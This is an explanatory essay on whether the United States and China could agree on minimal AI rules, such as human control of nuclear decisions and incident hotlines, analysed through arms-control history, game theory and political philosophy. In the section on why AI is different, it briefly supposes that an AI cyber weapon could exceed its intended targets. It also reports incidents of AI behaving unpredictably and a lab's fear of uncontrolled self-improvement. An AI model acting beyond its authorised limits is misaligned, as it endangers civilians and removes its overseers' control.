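# Can rival AI powers agree on minimal rules of coexistence?

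## What would a minimal ethic of coexistence between AI powers be?

A minimal ethic of coexistence is a short set of rules that rivals follow with each other without sharing values or ending their competition. AI powers are states able to develop or field advanced artificial intelligence for military, intelligence or cyber use, above all the United States and China. Both governments want to lead in AI, but both would lose badly from a war that neither had chosen or a weapon that spread beyond its target. A minimal ethic covers only these shared dangers.

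Under a minimal ethic of coexistence, rival AI powers would promise to refrain from a few acts and take a few precautions. This is much less than an alliance, in which states promise to fight for one another. It doesn't require shared values, since a government can keep the rules while openly calling the other's political system unjust. It also differs from disarmament, in which states cut or cap what they own. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studies a proposal of that kind, a treaty limit on the computing power used to train a model. Under a minimal ethic, both sides would stay free to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

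A minimal ethic of coexistence is hard to separate from deterrence. Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, describe deterrence as preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with harm far greater than any gain. Under deterrence alone, a state holds back only as long as it fears retaliation. A state that keeps a rule holds back even when it could probably strike unnoticed, and it regards any breach as wrong, including its own. But fear can turn into duty over time. Kissinger and Allison write of American and Soviet leaders who came to see avoiding nuclear war as "a cardinal responsibility". Those leaders had learned this from the size of each other's arsenals.

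### The forms a rule can take

The loosest form is tacit restraint, in which each side holds back because the other does, without a stated agreement. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although the nuclear powers never signed a general ban on use. Kissinger and Allison call this a de facto moratorium. A norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about how states ought to behave. Kissinger and Allison also write that Washington and Moscow agreed in informal talks to let each other conduct surveillance of their territory without interference.

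A political declaration is public but not legally binding. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, recalls the declaration Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in November 2024 on keeping human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or advance notice, lowers the risk that states misread each other without limiting their weapons. The standard example is the hotline the United States and the Soviet Union opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A treaty is legally binding. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the same two states limited their missile defences so that neither would feel pressed to strike first in a crisis.

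The boundaries between these forms are soft. After eighty years, nuclear non-use looks as much like a norm as like tacit restraint.

### Who the AI powers are, and how far apart they stand

In 2023 Kissinger and Allison counted two AI superpowers, the United States and China, because only they had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. A year earlier, in *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*, Schmidt (2022), a former chief executive of Google, used an index of national AI strength to place the two countries far ahead of about ten others, all American allies or partners. Russia is not in that second group, but it still belongs among the AI powers because a state can field AI that it could not have built. Schmidt notes that training a sophisticated model takes a great deal of computing power, while running a finished one generally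 does not.

In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States in AI. It had tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated up to then, in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI scored the models with a method used for school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Fitting this formula to the results gives each model a single score. V4 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, had more than ten times V4's odds of solving a given task.

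CAISI belongs to one of the two rivals, so its estimate calls for some caution. But it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen, in data through the end of 2025. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag might grow to as much as nine months.

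Other sources report a smaller gap. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index declared it "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. In CAISI's own table, V4 scores 90% and GPT-5.5 scores 96% on a well-known test of hard science questions, which looks like a tie. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, the scores were 44% and 78%. When the leading models already answer nearly every question on a test, a difference of a few points can reflect a lag of many months.

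Seven or eight months is therefore a fair working estimate of China's lag in 2026, though it may not reflect what China could do alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lag at 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not follow closely behind American work, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Even so, a dangerous ability that appears in an American model will probably appear in a Chinese one within a year. Washington cannot count on having such an ability to itself for long, so it has a reason to care which rules Beijing follows.

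### Why AI raises the question anew

Speed is the most familiar reason. In Schmidt's account, an AI-enabled cyberattack may come so fast that the victim has no time to evaluate the signs and must respond at once or lose its systems. A state may therefore build software that scans for signs of an attack and responds automatically, perhaps before the attack has happened. If its rival does the same, a false alarm can start an exchange of attacks that nobody ordered.

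The abilities of software are also hard to see, which is a serious problem when one party needs to verify that another is keeping its promise. Inspectors could count nuclear warheads, and experts knew their yields. But anyone who holds a trained AI system can copy it and run it on fairly small machines, and Schmidt judges that detecting such a system, or confirming its absence, is difficult or impossible with present technology. Even the state that owns an AI weapon may not know exactly what it will do.

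Civilian and military uses of AI are also hard to separate. OpenAI says the boundary between specialised military models and general ones is blurring as general systems take over specialised functions. A government that promised to give up "military AI" would have trouble saying which programs it meant. And because private companies lead AI development, at least in the United States, a government would be making promises about systems it neither built nor runs.

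Finally, some AI systems act without orders. A missile stays in its silo until somebody launches it, but an AI cyber weapon may adapt after release and go well beyond its intended targets. The problem extends beyond weapons. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had backed some kind of slowdown after a series of incidents in which AI behaved in unpredictable and disturbing ways, while neither government seemed willing to follow. A state could thus break a rule without deciding to, and its rival might be unable to tell whether the breach was deliberate.

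### Where the idea comes from

In a 2021 interview, Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state who helped open relations with China in the 1970s, said that the United States must always have an adequate defence but must also "work for coexistence" with China in high technology. He thought the two countries should limit their conflict by "some kind of understanding" (Zheng, *Kissinger warns China and US to guard against all-out artificial intelligence conflict*).

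*The Age of AI* (2021), which he wrote with Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, gave that understanding some content. According to Gardels's summary in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, the book treats total victory as an obsolete aim because rivals would be fighting over networks their own societies depend on. It proposes that rival leaders talk regularly and learn each other's doctrines and red lines. It also calls for a way to slow decisions in a crisis, so that people have time to think before doing anything irrevocable. Rivals would still pursue national advantage, but an "ethic of human preservation" should inform that pursuit. Gizmodo Australia quotes a related phrase from the book, competition "within a framework of verifiable limits".

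Kissinger and Allison added a historical argument for keeping the rules few. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority become the sole owner of atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union refused. The two enemies later reached piecemeal agreements, each serving a shared interest in less fallout, fewer mistakes or fewer nuclear states. Kissinger and Allison therefore expected little from a pause in AI development, its abolition or a world body to control it, since each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They proposed instead that Biden and Xi talk privately about how each saw the risks and what each was doing about them, and that a joint group of scientists prepare the next round of talks. An international agency might come later.

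The argument has a weakness, which the book partly concedes. It says that Cold War limits emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing, and that AI is difficult to observe. The history supports modest rules between enemies, but gives much less support to the "verifiable" part of the book's formula.

### Six candidate rules

Published proposals, together with one older cyber norm, yield six rules that could make up a minimal ethic.

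1. Humans decide on nuclear use. Schmidt proposed that Washington publicly affirm its existing policy to this effect and then seek the same commitment from others, and the Biden–Xi statement of 2024 is close to what he asked for. The rule is a case of human control, the requirement that a person, not a machine, takes a given decision; states differ on what it demands. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* counters that militaries are not handing nuclear decisions to AI anyway. If so, the rule costs little, which makes it an easy place to start and a weak sign of willingness to accept anything harder.

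2. No interference with nuclear command or early warning. These are the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a government learns of an attack and gives its orders. A state that suddenly loses them may conclude that a first strike has begun. In Gardels's account, *The Age of AI* recommends that nuclear states review their fail-safe systems to preclude cyberattacks on these assets. A mutual promise not to attack them goes a step further, in the spirit of the Cold War understanding on surveillance. Its edges are unclear: the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* counts over 100 separate systems in the US Air Force alone, so an intruder with some other target might touch one by mistake.

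3. No AI-run attack on vital civilian infrastructure in peacetime. The basis here is older than the current debate. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations set out a voluntary norm against cyber operations that intentionally damage another state's critical infrastructure, and the candidate rule applies it to attacks that AI conducts. Schmidt supplies a reason in NotPetya, the Russian malware of 2017, which did billions of dollars of damage around the world with only basic automation.

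4. No major military action started by a machine. The authors of *The Age of AI* would prevent systems that outpace human decision-makers from taking irretrievable actions with strategic consequences, while allowing automated defences. Much hangs on the word "major". A ship's gun that fires by itself at an incoming missile would pass; an automatic counterattack on the enemy's command network probably would not. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* no written statement from the talks included this.

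5. Warn the other side of dangerous AI incidents. This calls for an incident channel, a direct line for warning another government about a dangerous event involving AI. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set one up, alongside the regular talks that Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the US administration's official name since that month for what others call AI; it does not mean superhuman AI.) A line is only equipment, however. The rule is the duty to use it, including when the news is embarrassing.

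6. Keep the most dangerous capabilities from non-state groups. *The Age of AI* calls for a nonproliferation effort by the major AI powers, backed by diplomacy and the threat of force. Kissinger and Allison explain the shared interest: a terrorist with a Soviet bomb could have threatened America and the reverse, so each superpower had cause to tell the other how it guarded its weapons. AI is harder to guard, because most leading Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to download. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which found recent open models only four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. A rule that kept such abilities out of private hands for good would have to reach into what companies may publish.

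None of the six would stop espionage, export controls on chips or the race to build better models.

### Two tests

Can rivals come to share a rule, whether tacitly or on paper? A sceptical commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that China has long refused substantive arms control. It notes that when the US and China held official talks on AI safety in 2024, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Yet the same year ended with the joint statement on nuclear use, so the record gives more reason to doubt that rivals can agree on demanding rules than to doubt that they can agree on any.

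To last, an agreed rule has to survive changes in who is ahead and defection, in which one side breaks the rule, openly or in secret, while the other keeps it. Whether it survives may depend largely on why the parties keep it. In a modus vivendi, each side keeps the rule only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. In an overlapping consensus, the parties support the same rule for moral reasons of their own, so a shift in power gives them less reason to stop. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed in 1972, lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew to build the defences it had promised to forgo.

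## When does restraint pay, and when does defection?

Whether a rule lasts depends partly on what each side would gain by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a way to calculate this. Each state chooses restraint or racing (for a single rule, keeping it or breaking it), and a number called a payoff represents how much the state values each result. Writers on AI rivalry mostly use two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The payoffs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured Washington's or Beijing's.

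| What happens | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both states restrain themselves | 3 | 4 |
| A state races against a restrained rival | 5 | 3 |
| Both states race | 1 | 2 |
| A state restrains itself alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 against a restrained rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a racing one. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if they had shown restraint. A common argument for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace people at most tasks, is that if we don't build it, somebody else will, and that would be worse. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* finds the dilemma's reasoning in this argument but rejects the comparison with the AI race.

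The stag hunt is named for hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. In this game, a state does best by matching its rival. Joint restraint is stable because a state that broke away would see its payoff fall from 4 to 3, but joint racing is stable too. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a paper on cooperation among learning machines, says that players defect out of fear in a stag hunt and out of both fear and greed in a prisoner's dilemma.

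In the stag hunt, restraint is at least as good as racing when the rival is at least 2/3 likely to restrain itself. If that probability is *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. The two are equal when *p* = 2/3, and restraint is better above that. A state that puts the chance at 60% expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though it would much rather that neither state did.

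The more valuable joint restraint is, the less confident a state needs to be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. In its example, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races while its rival holds back, 1 if both race and 0 if only it holds back, assuming the payoff table is read in the order that fits the paper's argument. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. But the paper also describes a state that builds superintelligence because it expects a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does, and a 20% chance of an equally bad result if it leaves the field to China.

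### What evidence would tell the two games apart?

The answer depends on what a government would do if it knew for certain that its rival was holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma it would race anyway, and in a stag hunt it would hold back too. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a formula for telling which game the countries are in. The first country to reach AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If either accelerates, both face an expected loss of *c* because the technology is riskier. Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of coming first, while a slower country has a smaller chance, *x*. Accelerating against a restrained rival therefore brings a gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting *c*. If this gain exceeds *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma; if it is smaller, the race is a stag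 hunt. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 1.6, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1 and a stag hunt if *c* is 2.

The formula depends on how much haste improves the odds of winning, how much worse second place is, and how much danger haste adds. If Chinese laboratories keep reproducing American abilities within a year, second place is probably worth a good deal for most purposes. The added danger is much harder to estimate, and each country acts on the danger it perceives. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive it alike. If only one thinks the danger is small, that country faces a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever the other does, and the other races in response.

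A public promise of restraint is weak evidence of what a government will do. Even in the stag hunt, a government that plans to race does better if its rival shows restraint (a payoff of 3) than if its rival races too (2), so it has reason to promise restraint anyway. Willingness to accept burdensome checks on its own programmes would be better evidence, because a government that plans to race gains much less from offering them.

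Whether restraint pays may also depend on the rule. Most of these models concern the race to build AGI, which the six candidate rules don't restrict. A rule against interfering with a rival's nuclear early warning looks like a stag hunt, because a state that breaks it gains little unless it wants a war, and might start one by mistake. Planting AI-run malware in a rival's power grid is more tempting, because it could give the intruder a weapon for later at little immediate risk, so a rule against it is closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

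### When the rivals meet again

Repetition can make restraint the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the usual notation, the payoffs are *T* = 5 for cheating a restrained rival, *R* = 3 for joint restraint, *P* = 1 for joint racing and *S* = 0 for restraint alone. Suppose each state restrains itself until the other cheats, and then races permanently. The weight a state gives to the next round relative to the present one is *d*, a number between 0 and 1. The more patient a state is, and the more it expects the rivalry to last, the higher its *d*.

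Restraint for ever is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good if

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = 2/4 = 0.5.

If cheating goes unseen for *k* rounds, the cheat collects 5 in each round before retaliation starts, and the condition becomes *dᵏ* ≥ 0.5, or *d* ≥ 0.5^(1/*k*). For *k* = 4, *d* must be at least 0.84, compared with 0.5 for *k* = 1. States must be far more patient for restraint to pay when breaches stay hidden longer, which is why the speed of detection matters so much.

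A lead that ends the contest does more damage. Suppose the rival detects the cheating after one round, but with probability *q* the cheater has already won a permanent lead and collects 5 in every later round. Retaliation still works only with probability 1 − *q*, so restraint pays only if *d*(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.5. At *q* = 0.3, *d* must be at least 0.71, and above *q* = 0.5 no amount of patience is enough. Slower detection raises the threshold further. With four hidden rounds and *q* = 0.3, the condition becomes *d*⁴(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.5, and *d* must be at least 0.92.

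Permanent retaliation is a severe rule. It hurts the punisher too, who gets 1 instead of 3, and a false alarm would trigger it just as a real breach would. It also can't sustain cooperation if both sides know which round is the last. Abraham and colleagues point out that neither side then has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

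They think AGI creates a related difficulty, since its arrival would end the game. In their repeated model, AGI fails to arrive in a given round with probability *p*. Until it comes, each country earns *C* per round if both hold back and *F* if it accelerates alone. For countries that fix their strategy at the outset, joint restraint is stable if

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

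With the earlier numbers and *c* = 1, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. If *p* is 0.9, restraint has to yield only about 0.07 more per round than acceleration. If *p* is 0.5, it has to yield 0.6 more. Restraint is therefore easiest to sustain while both governments think AGI is far off, and gets harder as they come to think it is near.

Danger that builds up over time, by contrast, can favour restraint. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two reckless players earn 2 points each per round and two careful players earn 1 each, so at first there is no dilemma. But reckless players also accumulate a risk, *r*, of losing everything. Over a whole race, two careful players expect 59 points each, and two reckless ones expect 68 × (1 − *r*). Once *r* passes about 13%, both would be better off careful, though recklessness still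 earns more in any single round. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise suggests that cumulative risk could create conditions for cooperation.

### The security dilemma

So far we have taken the payoffs as given. Robert Jervis, a political scientist, argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that states that want only to be safe often arm against each other because the means by which one state protects itself usually threaten another, which then arms in turn. How bad this gets depends on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones and whether attack or defence has the advantage.

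If defence is stronger than attack and states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a state can make itself safe without alarming anyone. If attack is stronger and states can't tell the weapons apart, even a peaceful government has reason to arm first, and perhaps to strike first. The mixed cases are less severe. If defence is stronger but looks like offence, states may still arm without making each other much less safe. If attack is stronger but the weapons can be told apart, a state can show that it is peaceful by buying only defensive ones, and a rival's purchases of offensive weapons give warning.

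Defensive uses of AI are hard to tell from offensive ones, because a program that finds flaws in a computer network can help its owner repair them or an intruder exploit them. Katzke and Futerman make an exception for a project to build superintelligence, which they expect to stand out because it would need the largest data centres.

Whether attack or defence has the advantage seems to vary by domain. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) describes how drones, increasingly under AI control, have made a 20-mile-wide strip of the front in Ukraine nearly impassable, so that Russia can no longer advance. That favours the defender, but Ukraine's longer-range drones hit targets up to 1,000 miles away. In cyberspace, the speed of attack that Schmidt warned of seems to favour whoever moves first, and the tools for attack and defence look alike. This is Jervis's worst case, in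 which rules between AI powers would do the most good but be hardest to trust.

### Models of technology races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) introduced the model on which many later ones are based. Several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each chooses once how much care to take. Care slows a team down, and the winner's level of care sets the chance of disaster. More rivals and greater enmity make the race more dangerous. So does knowing where the teams stand, because a team that learns it is only just ahead or behind has a strong reason to cut safety.

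Later models change what the players can do or know. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let each side choose when to use a risky technology. Waiting lets a state learn more, but it gives up that benefit if it fears that its rival will move first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects spending on safety. Abraham and colleagues cite their work for the finding that changing who knows what can promote cooperation. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also cite it for the findings that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are nearly level and that a smaller prize for the winner makes caution more attractive.

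Roussel and colleagues also offer a model of their own, in which two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Racing makes a state likelier to win but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it does, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. The cost of that catastrophe, *C*, is a multiple of the value of a safe win. For two equally capable states, a winner who takes all and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give the following results:

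- Below a *C* of about 1.6, both race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt.
- Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can be confident of winning a race. A fourth pattern appears when the states are far apart. The leader has enough of a lead to pause, while the laggard races because it sees its one chance to overtake. The title of the experiment on falling behind suggests a similar result.

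The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence. It bases its claim that a pause is becoming more plausible on open letters, polls and safety summits between 2023 and 2025, nearly all of them Western. These are at best weak evidence of how either government now judges the danger, and they provide no evidence of Beijing's view.

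Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop the assumption that the players choose only once. They model two firms, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, slower than a firm's top speed of 1, and whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, a disaster may strike that ends both firms' profits. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety does. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. What happens depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous racing is:

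- If it is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing.
- If it lies between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both pacing and racing are stable.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, racing at all times is no longer stable, but pacing is.

With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9, close to the upper limit, where both firms would prefer pacing. A firm with a small lead still races, because if its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down.

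In the model, firms can also hide their progress for a fixed time *L*. A firm that cheats can then gain a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. If *g* is 0.5, six hidden months yield a lead equal to three months' work at full speed. At intermediate hazards, when the danger has a low enough ceiling, pacing survives only if *L* stays below a certain limit, so in this case seeing a rival's progress helps.

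This result differs from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's because the two models allow different responses to information. In the 2016 race, a team that learns where it stands can respond only by taking less care. In the 2026 model, a firm that learns its rival has exceeded the agreed pace can respond by racing, and the prospect of that response discourages the breach. News of a rival's progress is therefore most dangerous when the race is close, the prize is large and there will be no later round in which to respond. It helps when it shows, while there is still time to react, whether the rival is keeping a promise. Ideally, a state would reveal its compliance without revealing how near it is to winning.

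### Could a lead be decisive and lasting?

Everything said about *q* depends on whether one side can win a lead that its rival cannot counter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, predicted in 2024 that states with superintelligence would "wield complete dominance" over those without it. Abraham and colleagues are more cautious, and think the first state to make decisive advances in AGI could plausibly gain new markets, a military advantage, leverage over other states and influence over standards.

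The best reason to take a decisive lead seriously is that AI may speed up its own development. A gap of a few months could then widen too fast for the rival to close. Ferguson reports that in June 2026 Anthropic feared its models might be approaching unmanageable levels of self-improvement and called for a pause.

According to Katzke and Futerman, a decisive military advantage would require a sudden leap in military power, since gradual gains would let rivals build their own systems and keep up. The leap would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that the rival could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. And the rival must not see the lead coming early enough to interfere. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also challenges the assumption that the winner of the race would gain such an advantage.

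Ferguson's essay supports both sides. He argues that AI strongly favours major powers over small ones, but that military strength also depends on drone factories, battlefield data and the ability to reorganise an army. He names China as the most obvious beneficiary, although the United States leads in AI. He says the United States lost its war with Iran because its forces lacked the drones and industry to use that lead. This is an opinion essay, and other explanations of the war are possible, but it shows how a lead in AI models could fail to produce a military lead.

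On the evidence so far, a lasting American advantage is more plausible than a decisive one. To turn a lead of seven or eight months into a decisive advantage, the United States would have to find a way, in roughly that time, to disable China's nuclear forces, including weapons built to survive a surprise attack. Nothing in these sources shows that AI is close to making that possible. If rapid self-improvement arrives, the estimate of *q* should rise sharply. Until then, breaking one of the narrower rules is unlikely to win the whole contest, so the threat of retaliation keeps most of its deterrent effect. But a government that wrongly expects a decisive lead will race just as hard as one that is right.

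### When a state is not one player

All these calculations treat a country, or a firm standing in for one, as a single actor with stable goals. Roussel and colleagues concede that real policy results from games within each country. An American president faces an election every four years and may value the next round much less than the country as a whole would. A change of government can suddenly change *d* in the repeated game.

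Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer the pace of development, but companies may also influence it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, warn that the companies developing AI may give national interests too little weight. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing exercises that produced three kinds of race: between companies alone, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. A company could therefore break a rule that its government meant to keep. A rival committed to permanent retaliation would treat this as a breach and start racing.

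The usual payoffs also leave out the shame of cheating and the damage to a cheat's reputation. Finke describes an agreement with only minor material penalties, which states comply with mainly to protect their reputations. Suppose that shame or lost reputation costs a state *m* in every round in which it cheats. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, the condition for restraint becomes *d* ≥ (2 − *m*)/(4 − *m*). With *m* = 1, the required patience falls from 1/2 to 1/3. With *m* = 2, cheating brings no gain, however long it would stay hidden. If the cheating is hidden, though, the cost has to come from shame, since an undetected breach doesn't harm the state's reputation. The rival can't observe whether a state would feel that shame, and has to judge from its past behavior.

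## Can states with different moral codes share rules?

Shame restrains a government only if its leaders think they are doing wrong. American, Chinese and Russian leaders disagree about individual rights, about whether a government needs competitive elections, and about when outsiders may interfere in another country's affairs. A sceptic can turn this disagreement into an argument against any shared rules for AI:

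1. States reliably keep a rule only if they share the values behind it.
2. The AI powers don't share those values.
3. Any rule they agree on will therefore be empty, because its wording is too loose to forbid anything, or they will break it once keeping it becomes costly.

Some evidence supports the second premise. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition* (Pomozova and Litvak, 2025) compares official texts on AI ethics from the United States, the European Union, China and Russia. Nearly all of them contain the same principles, including safety, transparency and respect for human rights, but Pomozova and Litvak think the shared wording often hides different aims. American and European documents stress inclusivity and gender balance, while Russian and Chinese ones do not. Vladimir Putin has said that traditional culture should regulate technological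 progress, and named Tolstoy, Dostoevsky and Chekhov as guides. Pomozova and Litvak want Russia to lead a coalition of states with similar values, so they have some interest in finding moral differences, but these differences are clear enough in the texts.

The first premise is weaker than it looks. Drivers of every faith keep to the same side of the road because nobody gains by using the other. A rule against interfering with nuclear early warning may work the same way. The premise is stronger where a state can gain by cheating, as it might by planting malware in a rival's power grid. In such cases, only the fear of getting caught restrains a state that doesn't believe in the rule.

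### Common rules without a common culture

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, rejected the first premise in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He distinguished a system of states, whose members only have to take account of one another, from a society of states, whose members regard themselves as bound by common rules and take part in common institutions such as diplomacy and international law. Bull thought states form a society because each wants some limit on violence, some assurance that others will keep their promises, and secure possession of what it has. A government can want these things whatever it believes about God, markets or democracy. Even during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union kept embassies in each other's capitals, signed treaties and defended their actions by appealing to rules the other also recognised, as the United States and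 China do today.

The main objection to Bull's theory comes from his own account of history. He observed that earlier societies of states, such as the Greek cities and early modern Europe, all rested on a common culture, which helped their members understand each other and gave them some shared values. The worldwide society that grew out of Europe's has much less common culture. Bull's theory therefore explains why rivals would want rules, but gives less reason to expect them to agree on what a rule means.

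Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, offers a reason to doubt the second premise. In *Thick and Thin* (1994) he recalls watching pictures of demonstrators in Prague in 1989 who carried signs reading "Truth" and "Justice". Although he shared little of their culture, he understood at once that they wanted an end to official lies and arbitrary arrests. Walzer calls what he shared with them thin morality, a short list of prohibitions, such as those against murder, torture and tyranny, that people recognise across cultures. A society's thick morality is its full set of ideas about how to live, including how to distribute health care or schooling. In Walzer's account, people start with a thick morality and discover its overlap with others' later, usually in a crisis, rather than building it up from a thin one.

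If Walzer is right, Americans and Chinese can agree that it is wrong to cut off the power to a city's hospitals without agreeing on what makes a government legitimate. But thin agreement often breaks down when people have to apply it. The marchers in Prague would have started arguing as soon as they had to design a health service, and governments may likewise agree on "human control" as a slogan but disagree about how to apply it. Walzer's minimum also condemns tyranny, and one government in a pact may regard the other as a tyranny, so a minimal ethic of coexistence would have to be thinner than his.

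### Would a truce survive a shift in power?

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that whether an agreement lasts depends on why each side accepts it. His example in *Political Liberalism* (1993) is the conflict between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They tolerated each other where neither could win, but either would have stopped if it had become strong enough. Rawls called this a modus vivendi. He contrasted it with an overlapping consensus, in which each faith would find a reason in its own teaching to reject persecution, and would go on tolerating the other even if it became the stronger.

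This is the hardest objection to rules that rest on interest alone, especially for AI, where an advance could shift power quickly. If China closed its lag of seven or eight months, or the United States opened a much larger lead, the stronger side might see no further reason to hold back. But a modus vivendi lapses only when a shift in power makes the rule run against one side's interests. As long as each side has nuclear missiles that could survive a first strike, each has reason to want the other's early warning to work, whoever has the better AI models. A rule against AI-run attacks on infrastructure is more vulnerable to such shifts, because a state that came to trust its own defences would have less to fear from retaliation.

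Rawls also thought a modus vivendi could grow into something better, as people who first kept a rule for their own advantage came to value its benefits and trust each other. But he was writing about citizens who live for generations under one constitution and one set of courts, and states share no comparable institutions. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls extended common principles only to liberal peoples and others he called decent, which must respect basic human rights. He might well have excluded today's China and Russia.

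An overlapping consensus on a single rule is easier to imagine. An American official might condemn an AI-run attack on a power grid because it endangers civilians, and a Chinese official because it violates sovereignty. They would support the same rule for different moral reasons, but in some cases those reasons would lead to different verdicts. If American software disabled only China's internet censorship system, without endangering civilians, Beijing would consider it a grave breach and many Americans would disagree that it was a breach at all.

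Some writers think states should aim for a truce. The Carnegie Council's *A Requiem for the Rules-Based Order* (2023) draws on Nietzsche's idea that values grow out of the experience of particular peoples, and concludes that no civilisation can expect its own values to bind the rest. It recommends a "value-neutral" ethic of dialogue, non-interference and respect for the rank of every major power, leading to a modus vivendi. This ethic isn't fully value-neutral, because it treats peaceful coexistence as good in itself. Accepting "spheres of interest", as the essay does, could also mean keeping the peace by sacrificing the interests of the great powers' smaller neighbours. And because the essay bases a state's status mainly on its relative power, a shift in power would change what each state could demand. The essay doesn't answer this objection, which is the one Rawls raised.

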